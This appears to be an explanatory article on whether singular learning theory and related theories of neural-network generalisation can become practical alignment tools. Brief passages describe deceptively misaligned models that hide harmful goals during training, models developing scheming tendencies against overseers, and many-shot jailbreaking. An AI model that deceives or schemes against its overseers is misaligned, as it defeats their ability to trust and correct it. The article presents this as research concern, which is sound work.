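# Can theories of how neural networks generalise become practical alignment tools?

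## Why training data do not settle behaviour, and what a tool would have to do

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs outside its training data. A language model learns from a fixed collection of text and will later answer questions that appear nowhere in it. Researchers build theories of generalisation to predict what kind of answer the model will give, based on the data, the network and the training method. One prominent example is singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical account of learning that Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades.

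These theories matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, because developers cannot train or test a system on every situation it will face. It is not yet known whether any of the theories can become an alignment tool, meaning a repeatable procedure with known error rates that lets a developer diagnose, forecast or change whether a model behaves as intended.

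### How training and testing work

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Current models have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens.

Training starts from random parameters. A loss function turns each of the model's outputs into a number that is high when the output is bad. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Write w for the whole list of parameters and L(w) for the average loss over the training examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of L with respect to every parameter and moves each one a little way downhill:

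w′ = w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a training run repeats the step up to millions of times. Developers choose the data, the loss, the architecture and the settings of the optimiser (the update procedure), and training produces the rule that the finished network follows without anyone writing it down.

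To check that the network has done more than memorise, developers hold back part of the data and measure the network's error on it after training, which is called the test error. When the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, a low test error is good evidence of how the network will perform on further examples from that source, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on anything else. Almost every deployed model meets some distribution shift, which is a difference between its training inputs and the inputs it receives in use.

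### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer wants a reward model, a network that scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones. Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. The loss depends on the gap between the two scores and shrinks as the marked answer's score rises above the other's. Suppose also that the raters always picked the correct answer and that, in this data, the correct answer always happened to be the longer one.

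Two rules now fit the data. One gives high scores to correct answers and the other to long answers. If there are 10,000 pairs and 1,000 are held back for testing, both rules rank every pair correctly. They can reach the same training loss, and both have zero test error.

The two rules give different results as soon as the reward model is used. Given a correct two-line answer and a full page of confident error, the first rule scores the short answer higher and the second scores the page higher. The damage also grows, because the other model is trained to raise its score. Under the length rule, its answers get longer whether or not they get more accurate. Soon they are unlike any that raters compared, so the reward model has helped cause the distribution shift under which it fails.

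Real preference data would be less clean than this example, because they would contain some short correct answers that count against the length rule. But if there are only a few, the length rule raises the loss only slightly, and SLT describes conditions under which learning favours a simple, slightly wrong solution over a complicated, accurate one.

The training distribution does not single out one solution, a problem usually called underspecification, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) discuss in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper on data and alignment. Many parameter settings reach an equally low loss, and some of them solve the task in different ways and so behave differently outside that distribution. Which one training reaches depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit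 the data equally well. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, takes the same view in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, which lists the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the training material and even the way software cuts text into tokens among the sources of this bias.

Wider testing can check a suspicion that someone already holds. Anyone who suspects the length rule, for example, can write fifty short correct answers and fifty long wrong ones and have the result the same afternoon, and a theory is unlikely to be quicker. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues still hold that standard testing cannot give assurance of safety for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Their argument is strongest where the list of relevant situations is endless, since nobody writes a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. A harder case is a deceptively misaligned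 model, which UK AISI describes as the worst case. Developers cannot tell such a model from an aligned one during training, and it pursues harmful goals once in use. More tests of the familiar kind would add little against it. The Institute presents such a model as a possibility to guard against, and does not claim that anyone has found one.

### Alignment as a choice of data

The gap between data and behaviour matters because developers rely mostly on data to put their intentions into a network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review the main alignment methods and conclude that all of them work by changing the data the model effectively learns from.

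In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on selected examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons, usually through a reward model like the one above. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI produces training material by having a model apply a written list of principles to drafts of answers. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. In all of these methods, the developer's intentions affect the parameters only through examples and scores, which determine the loss and then the gradient steps.

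Within training, the claim looks right if "data" includes rewards, since in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples and the score determines how strongly each one counts. A developer who wants a more honest model and a developer who wants one that programs better can use the same network and optimiser, and mostly change the examples and the scores. UK AISI also lists controls that are not data, such as the learning-rate schedule and the architecture. The claim doesn't cover the filters and monitors that companies place around a finished model, because these do not train it.

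The problem with the reward model is therefore a general one. An assistant might be trained on 5,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, where every request is blunt and in English. These examples fit the rule "refuse harmful requests", but they also fit "refuse blunt requests in English that mention these topics". More examples rule out more of the unwanted rules, but which ones remain, and which of those the network will follow, depends on its inductive bias.

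Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that anyone who hopes to align a model by shaping its data must understand how data shape the network's internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation. They consider two objections, that such understanding may be unnecessary and that it may be out of reach. They answer with an analogy to earlier dangerous technologies, arguing that people should not expect to get by safely with a shallow, empirical grasp of how neural networks develop. The analogy does little to meet the second objection, because whether theory is within reach depends on what its tools can do.

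### From explaining to steering

People can nearly always explain a failure after it has happened. UK AISI says in its agenda that most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures in language models amount to "post-hoc stories", for example that the model latched onto a brittle shortcut. It wants quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure, and it names two cases. In the reversal curse, a model that has learned from text that A is B often cannot say that B is A. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with sample exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests, until the model complies as well.

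The reward-model example shows why the shortcut story is weak. If the network had turned out to score correctness, an observer could just as easily have said that it had grasped the underlying concept. An explanation that fits either outcome cannot predict which one will occur, so a developer cannot act on it in advance.

Diagnosis means finding a property of a model that has already been trained, such as whether a reward model follows length or correctness. A blind trial would test whether a procedure can do this. Researchers would train many reward models, deliberately making some follow length, and hand them over without labels. They would then count how many bad models the procedure catches and how many good ones it flags. Both counts matter. Suppose a procedure catches 90 per cent of bad models and flags 10 per cent of good ones. Among 1,000 models, of which 10 are bad, it would flag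 9 bad models and 99 good ones, so only one flagged model in twelve would be bad. The procedure also has to do better than an afternoon's worth of hand-written tests, or work in cases where nobody knows which tests to write.

A forecast states a property of a model before anyone can observe it. From the data and the planned training run, a developer might predict that a reward model will score answers by length, or that it will start with length and switch to correctness after roughly a given number of steps. To show that a forecasting method works, researchers have to record its predictions in advance, make them precise enough to turn out wrong, and score them over many runs, including runs unlike those used to develop the method. The scores mean little unless researchers compare them with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common outcome or extrapolating from smaller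 models. UK AISI would like to forecast when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies (working covertly against its overseers), so that developers could step in before the harm and before paying for the run.

Steering means changing the training to produce a chosen property. Testing it requires a controlled experiment that compares the same run with and without the change. The experimenters must repeat the comparison from several random starting points because, as UK AISI points out, runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions. They must also check that the change has not made something else worse, and that the wanted behaviour holds on inputs unlike the data they altered, since the change may only have replaced one narrow rule with another.

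A developer can steer a model without forecasting its behaviour, for example by adding a thousand short correct answers to the training data and observing the result. The agenda calls this "trial-and-error" and warns against building very capable systems this way. A theory could help the developer choose which examples to add before paying for a training run. Researchers have tried this on several tasks, including removing a reward model's length bias. Even an accurate forecast may not identify anything the developer can change.

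A tool's error rates are hardest to measure for the failures that matter most. Researchers can easily train many reward models that favour longer answers, but they have no stock of naturally occurring deceptive models to test a detector on. They have to make deceptive models themselves, and a detector that works on those may not generalise to naturally occurring ones, as a useful tool would have to.

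### Who works on the problem

Timaeus is the organisation most closely tied to SLT in alignment. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) made its founding public in October 2023. The organisation set out to develop SLT alongside developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. The mathematics already existed, but in its first progress update Timaeus (2024) said its main uncertainties were whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models.

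UK AISI's Alignment Project is a grant fund with a much wider remit. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by 20 February 2026, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The first round drew more than 800 applications and led to 60 grants in fields including economics, cognitive science and learning theory, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They want to find out whether this makes the result of training easier to predict, and whether they can use it to steer a network towards complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones. The Institute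 had planned a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

In June 2026, researchers from the Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus launched a joint non-profit named Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026). Two weeks later its leader, Geoffrey Irving, until then UK AISI's chief scientist, renamed it Resolution because a formal verification start-up already had the first name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). In early July it announced $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The base grant is $108 million, and Resolution will receive the other $52 million only if its hiring and its need for computing power justify it. Coefficient Giving called the grant its largest ever for AI safety (*We're Urgently Scaling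 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Resolution says it has since merged with Timaeus and is approaching 30 staff (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 445*).

In its launch post, Resolution made a criticism of the AI companies similar to the one in the Institute's agenda. It argued that most of their alignment methods are reactive, meaning that they work but give no principled insight into whether or when they will fail. Resolution wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. SLT is one of its bets, alongside work on game theory and on supervising systems whose output people cannot judge unaided. Resolution concedes that SLT cannot give the full picture by itself and that all of its bets could fail.

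## How singular learning theory says which solution wins

SLT treats training as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings. After seeing the data, it updates the prior to a posterior, in which each setting's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the setting assigned to the data. When two rules fit the data about equally well, as length and correctness did for the reward model, SLT compares the total posterior probability of the parameter settings that implement each rule.

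### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics can calculate this weight for regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a regular model by two conditions. Different parameter settings must always give different predictions. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions change when the parameters move slightly, must also be positive definite, meaning that a small move in any direction changes the predictions. A straight line with a slope and an intercept meets both conditions. A model that fails either one is singular.

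Neural networks fail both. Many use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. If the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any value without affecting the output. Whole lines and surfaces of parameter settings therefore compute the same function, and the loss is constant along them.

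The amount of this freedom depends on the solution. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can leave its fourth neuron idle, or let it duplicate the third and split the outgoing weights between the two in any proportion. If fitting the data required all four neurons, neither option would exist. The number of parameters is the same in both cases, but the settings that fit the data well fill much more of the parameter space in the first.

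For a regular model with d parameters, the standard measure of complexity is d/2. The loss near the best setting is a quadratic bowl, so the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum extend a distance proportional to √ε in each of d directions, and their volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). In a neural network, some directions are flat and others rise more slowly than a quadratic, so d/2 is too high. d/2 is also the same for every solution the network can represent, so we can't use it to choose between them.

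### The learning coefficient

Write K(w) for the excess loss of a setting w, meaning its loss minus the loss at the nearby minimum, and V(ε) for the volume of settings with K(w) < ε. Watanabe found the law that replaces ε^(d/2). As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the learning coefficient. When m is 1, which covers the examples below, the volume simply shrinks like ε^λ. Lau and colleagues apply the law to the surroundings of a single minimum and call the exponent there the local learning coefficient (LLC). A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so a large share of the nearby settings is almost as good as the best one.

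For example, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, each ranging from −1 to 1. If K = u² + v², the settings with K < ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. This equals d/2, as expected for a regular model.

If K = (u + v)², the loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters. The settings with K < ε form a diagonal strip where u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2, and the model has the same complexity as a model with one parameter.

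If K = a⁴b², the excess loss is zero wherever a or b is zero. In the quarter of the square where both are positive, every value of b gives K < ε when a is below ε^(1/4), which contributes an area of ε^(1/4). When a is larger, b has to stay below √ε/a², and integrating this bound over a adds ε^(1/4) − √ε. The total is 2ε^(1/4) − √ε, and the first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Counting free directions would have given 1/2. λ is lower because the fourth power makes the valley along a = 0 much flatter than a quadratic one.

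| Excess loss K | Where K is zero | λ | Share of the square with K below 10⁻⁴ | Share with K below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | One point | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| (u + v)² | A line | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| a⁴b² | Two crossing lines | 1/4 | 19% | 2% |

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an error that is already small, because each bit used to describe a setting halves the region where it could lie.

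Exact values of λ are hard to obtain. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) seeks them for deep linear networks and three-layer ReLU networks, and explains that algebraic geometers have mostly studied the equivalent quantity over the complex numbers, where it behaves differently. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

### Free energy and the choice between two solutions

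The posterior weight of a region of parameter space, before normalisation, is

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where n is the number of training examples, L the average training loss, φ the prior, and the integral runs over the region. The free energy is F = −log Z (all logarithms here are natural), so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

A short argument shows how λ enters. Compared with the best setting in the region, a setting with excess loss K counts for e^(−nK). This is close to 1 when K is well below 1/n and negligible when K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL), with L now the loss at the best setting, times the volume of settings with K < 1/n. By the volume law that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

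F ≈ nL + λ log n

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) give the full expansion, which also has a term −(m−1) log log n and a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. They apply it separately to different regions of the same network. The prior affects only the remainder, so its influence fades as data accumulate.

Now take a simple solution with λ = 50 and a complex one with λ = 200 whose loss is lower by 0.001. The complex solution has the lower free energy once its advantage in loss exceeds its disadvantage in complexity:

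0.001 × n > 150 × log n

With one million examples, the left side is 1,000 and the right side about 2,070, so the simple solution has nearly all the posterior weight. The sides are equal near n = 2.2 million. At three million, the left side is 3,000 and the right side about 2,240, so the complex solution has nearly all the weight. The change is abrupt: at the crossing point, adding 10,000 examples, less than half a per cent more data, moves the odds from even to roughly 11,000 to 1 in favour of the complex solution. The crossing point is approximate because this calculation leaves out the expansion's remainder. A difference of 100 between the two solutions' remainders would move it by about 5 per cent.

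The same arithmetic applies to the reward model. Suppose that the length rule has λ = 50, the correctness rule has λ = 200, and there are one million comparisons. If the longer answer is always correct, the losses are equal and the length rule leads by 150 log n, or about 2,070. More data of the same kind only increase its lead. Now suppose that in some comparisons the correct answer is the shorter one, and that each of these adds 2 units to the length rule's loss. If the λ values don't change, the correctness rule overtakes at about 1,040 such comparisons, or 0.1% of the data. With only 500, the length rule still has nearly all the weight, even though it misranks all of them.

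These λ values are invented. To make the calculation, a developer would need the real values before training, for rules the network has not yet learned.

### What a phase transition is

Machine-learning researchers often call any sudden change in a training curve a phase transition, but the term has a narrower meaning in SLT. Chen and colleagues divide parameter space into regions, which they call phases, and rank them by free energy. A phase transition happens at the sample size where two phases swap places in the ranking. If one of the two had the most posterior weight of any phase, most of the posterior jumps to the other. The definition refers to changes in the number of examples, not training steps.

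They tested the prediction on a very small network that compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions can be drawn as polygons in the plane, with one corner for each feature the network represents. The network has 18 parameters, so the classical count gives a complexity of 9. The six-cornered solution has λ = 8.5, because rotating the polygon changes nothing, which frees one direction. The five-cornered solution ignores one feature, which frees three more parameters and lowers λ to 7, but its loss is higher (0.0687 against 0.0482).

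The free-energy formula predicted a switch from five corners to six near a sample size of n = 600. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work with far less data than its proof assumes, at least in a network small enough for exact calculation. With these losses, the formula's two leading terms alone put the switch at about 445, so the agreement depends on further terms too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constants can matter when n is small.

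### From λ to test error

The free energy also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Such a learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. The probability it gives to the next example equals the value of Z with that example included divided by the value without it, so its expected loss on that example is the expected increase in F when n grows by one. Under the formula, this is

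L + λ log((n+1)/n) ≈ L + λ/n

Of two solutions with the same loss, the one with the lower λ therefore has the lower expected test error. With one million examples, λ = 50 adds 0.00005 to the expected loss and λ = 200 adds 0.0002.

Even within SLT, the winning solution is not always the one with the lowest test error. In the worked example, the complex solution has the lower expected test error once 0.001 exceeds 150/n, at 150,000 examples, but the posterior doesn't switch to it until 2.2 million. In between, the learner keeps the solution that predicts worse. This is because a solution's posterior weight depends on how well it would have predicted the whole dataset from the first example onwards, and the complex solution needs many examples to make up for its poor early predictions.

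A developer normally uses one trained network rather than an average over the posterior. The expected error of a single setting drawn from the posterior, L + (λ + ν)/n, matches this practice more closely. The extra constant ν, called the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the loss on each example varies across the posterior.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argues that none of this explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 training images. Such a network can usually fit the training images together with random labels on the test images, so it can represent a great many functions that fit the training data but fail on other images. Yet training tends to find a function that also works on new images.

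Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that a low λ implies a simple function. His counterexample is a learning machine that satisfies the theory's assumptions and uses 15 parameters to represent polynomials of degree four or less. Many of these polynomials pass through a single data point, and the simplest is the natural guess. But he arranged the parameters so that, by his reckoning, a complicated polynomial has the lowest λ, which biases the machine towards that polynomial instead of the simplest one.

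Skalse argues that inductive bias depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map, which determines the function each parameter setting computes. SLT's theorems hold for almost any prior and map, so they cannot explain why neural networks do better than the polynomial machine. The bound on test error is reassuring only if one already believes that the machine's built-in bias suits real problems. Skalse adds that the theorems concern unlimited data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation. They also require a very smooth loss function, which ReLU networks do not have.

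Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of both the LLC paper and the polygon study, separated two questions in his reply. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when a penalty of d/2 seems to rule this out. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to explaining it, though several points remain open, including the use of an infinite-data limit. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed that SLT does not explain this, though it reduces the question to why L, λ and ν are low for such networks. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

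They also agreed that some introductions to SLT had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse criticised, among others, a post by Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus that equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation. Murfet defended the post as more careful than its title but accepted that readers could take too much from it. The stronger claim still appears on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, where the summary of a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, opens with the statement that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize".

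Other replies defended the link between λ and simplicity for neural networks. Liam Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate reasonably well with simplicity in practice, though his introductory sequence *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* describes the theory's bearing on modern deep learning as "still speculative". Another commenter said the example is unusual because every parameter setting in the polynomial machine has the same symmetries, whereas a neural network has extra ones at particular settings. When two neighbouring pieces of a piecewise linear function line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the output, so a simpler function leaves more parameters free. A third commenter argued that simple data lead to low λ, using the example of a four-neuron network learning a function that needs only three. Skalse thinks the correlation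 is probably real, but answers that it has to be added as an assumption about neural networks because it does not follow from the theorems.

Skalse is right about the explanation of generalisation, and the theory's leading defender conceded the point. The criticism matters less for SLT as a possible tool. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model will favour longer answers does not need λ to match human ideas of simplicity. If the polynomial machine favours a complicated function, a theory that identifies that function in advance is useful. One commenter similarly argued that if networks learn what is simple as measured by λ, then λ is the right measure. For SLT to work as a tool, its formula must be accurate at realistic amounts of data.

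Dmitry Vaintrob's later critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the formula is exact for a large enough n, but argues that the error at any finite n could be enormous in a network with very many parameters, even exponential in something like the number of parameters. The guarantee also requires exactly flat directions, while a real network may have directions that are only nearly flat. The polygon experiment does not settle the matter, because its 18 parameters and 600 examples are far fewer than a language model's.

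### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

Developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch procedure described earlier, or a variant of it, rather than by computing the posterior. If SGD settles on different solutions from those with the most posterior weight, the free-energy formula may be correct for the posterior and still give the wrong forecast for training.

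There is a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance between training and sampling from the posterior. Random batches make each gradient step noisy, and gradient descent with the right kind of noise, called Langevin dynamics, samples from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that the noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and at every point of parameter space, but the noise from real batches varies with both direction and position. More recent derivations relax this condition without removing it. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes that the noise changes only slowly across parameter space and that batches are much smaller than the dataset.

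Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse, made the best-known experimental case for a close match in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In the main experiment, they trained a network with two wide hidden layers a million times, from different random starts, to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped when the network classified all of them correctly. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images and treated each distinct list of labels, of which about 10³⁰ are possible, as a separate function. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

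The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The correlation also appeared with other optimisers and architectures, and on clothing images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the posterior is the main influence on what SGD finds and that the optimiser's settings make a smaller difference.

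The definition of a function limits what the experiment shows about alignment. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 50 or 100 test items from the training distribution. By that standard, a reward model that follows length and one that follows correctness are the same function, because they agree on every held-back pair. The experiment shows that SGD and Bayesian sampling arrive at similar answers on familiar inputs, but not that they arrive at the same rule.

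A more direct comparison uses a method called guess and check, which draws random parameters until a setting happens to fit the training data. This amounts to sampling from a posterior without gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts conflicting results from experiments with this method. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check generalised about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that it did worse, and attributed the earlier result to how the networks were initialised and the loss was normalised. Yang and colleagues used a simulation technique from physics to estimate how much of parameter space generalises well, and their findings supported Chiang and colleagues' result in most of their cases.

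Pakman and colleagues suspected that the small amount of data was responsible, since Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples before guessing became too slow. They built image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They compared 30, 300 and 600 training images, and the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging for SLT, which is a theory of large samples, but results from 600 images and two-valued weights are weak evidence about language models.

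The theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a network reconstructs a hidden matrix from a few measurements. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check deteriorates until it is no better than ignoring the data, while earlier work shows that gradient descent generalises well. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect. The width result proves that the two methods can generalise differently. It does not contradict SLT's theorems, because it holds the data fixed while the network grows, whereas they hold the network fixed while the data grow. Large models are big networks trained on a lot of data, so neither limit obviously describes them.

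SGD can also differ from the Bayesian posterior because it moves in small steps and may never cross a barrier of high loss, whereas the posterior can shift its weight between regions however far apart they are. Chen and colleagues state that there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and sudden changes during training. In their network, the switch from five corners to six appeared in the posterior but not in the SGD runs. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that any transitions seen in training have counterparts in the posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) identifies a related problem: training with no noise can end at a different point from training with a tiny amount of noise for an unlimited time, and only the second matches the posterior.

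Some recent work tries to correct the Bayesian account. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, with some regions hard to reach. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is, and they report supporting experiments on several models. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses the training process directly and finds that noisy gradient steps are drawn towards more singular regions, the same direction as in SLT. Its result concerns very small steps on a fixed dataset, rather than the ever larger dataset in SLT.

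Skalse is less worried about this gap than some of SLT's supporters, because he considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling not to count the difference against the theory. One commenter disagreed, pointing to small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which sometimes memorise the answers and sometimes learn the general method. Skalse replied that the memorising solution has some posterior weight, so it should sometimes appear. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to count how often training ends in each solution and compare those frequencies with the posterior.

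The evidence supports using the posterior as a first approximation to SGD on familiar inputs, with known exceptions. It is too weak to support forecasts of a particular training run, because the exceptions include the kind of jump between solutions that the free-energy formula is meant to predict.

### What the formula leaves open under distribution shift

In the free-energy formula, L is the loss on the training distribution, and λ also depends on that distribution, as Lau and colleagues note. The expected test error, L + λ/n, applies to new examples from the same distribution. None of these quantities measures what a solution does with inputs from outside that distribution.

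In the reward-model example, the formula could at best show that a solution with λ = 50 beats one with λ = 200. It would not show that the first is the length rule, or that it gives a high score to a page of confident error. Someone would have to work out separately what each solution does on unusual inputs. Two solutions could also have the same loss and the same λ but behave differently in use, and the leading terms of the formula would not distinguish them.

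## Measuring a model's complexity and watching it change during training

To compare two solutions by free energy, researchers need λ for each, and for most networks they have to estimate it. They use an estimator that Lau and colleagues designed for large models. It starts from a trained network, repeatedly shifts the weights (here meaning all the parameters) at random, and measures how much the loss rises.

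A developer can repeat the estimate on checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and watch how it changes. To work as an alarm, the estimate would have to change before a new behaviour appeared. It would also have to work better than curvature (how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights), which researchers can measure without SLT.

### From the volume law to a number

The estimator follows from the volume law, by which the volume of weights with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ. Suppose we draw weights near the trained network, with the probability of each draw scaled by e^(−nβK), where K is now the draw's excess loss. Draws with higher loss are then less likely. With β = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A smaller β gives a tempered posterior, in which higher losses are more likely. β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics.

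The volume law then determines how often each excess loss turns up. The probability of drawing an excess loss near K is proportional to

K^(λ−1) e^(−nβK)

This is a standard distribution (the gamma distribution), and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ therefore gives λ:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at the trained weights)

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe proved that, at this temperature, the posterior average of nL matches the free energy in its leading terms. The free energy is roughly nL at the trained weights plus λ log n, so subtracting that nL from the average and dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ.

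With one million examples, log n is 13.8 and nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the draws is 0.001 higher than the trained network's loss, λ̂ is about 72. An error of 0.0001 in the average loss would change the estimate by about 7, so the method needs many draws.

Nobody can draw directly from this distribution for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights w* and repeats the step

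w′ = w − (η/2) [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards w*. The noise adds a random amount, with variance η, to each weight. SGLD computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, so one step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The researchers discard the initial stretch of the resulting chain of weights and put the average loss over the rest into the formula for λ̂.

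### What the settings do

The inverse temperature β determines how far up the sides of the valley the draws go. Where the volume law holds exactly, the choice of β doesn't affect the estimate, because the average rise in loss is inversely proportional to β. In a real network, the loss can have a different shape at different heights, so the estimate can depend on β.

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the draws are pulled towards the trained network. In a flat direction the loss does not change, so only this pull opposes the noise, and a long enough chain settles at a typical distance of 1/√γ from the starting weight, which is 0.1 for γ = 100 and 1 for γ = 1. If γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the loss gradient and the draws no longer depend on the local geometry. If γ is too small, the chain can wander to weights with a lower loss than the starting point and make λ̂ negative,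 which is impossible for a true λ. A negative estimate can also mean that the network was not near a minimum when sampling began.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size η the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't have time to spread out and λ̂ comes out too low. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors, which push λ̂ up or make the chain diverge. As a check, they calculate how often an exact sampler would have accepted the steps, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. Their printed advice is to increase the step size when acceptance falls below this range, but this contradicts their own explanation that large steps cause the errors.

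The chain also has to run until its loss stops rising. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate may be much too low. In their tests on linear and image networks, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 per cent of every chain.

### Checks against known values, and the cost

Deep linear networks provide the best test. They have many layers but no ReLU or other nonlinearity, so the whole network only multiplies its input by a matrix. Their loss landscapes are still highly singular, and Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these networks, ranging from about a thousand to a hundred million parameters, and found that the estimates were close to the exact values whether they started from the true solution or from weights that SGD had found.

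The test shows that the sampler can recover λ in a space of a hundred million dimensions, but it needed different settings for each network size. The step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, and the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Some chains still diverged. The advice on choosing settings comes largely from these linear networks, and language models have no known value of λ to check the estimates against.

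In a separate check on a small ReLU network, SGLD's results agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its own numerical errors. This suggests that SGLD's small batches introduce little error, but the network had only 20 neurons in each of its two hidden layers.

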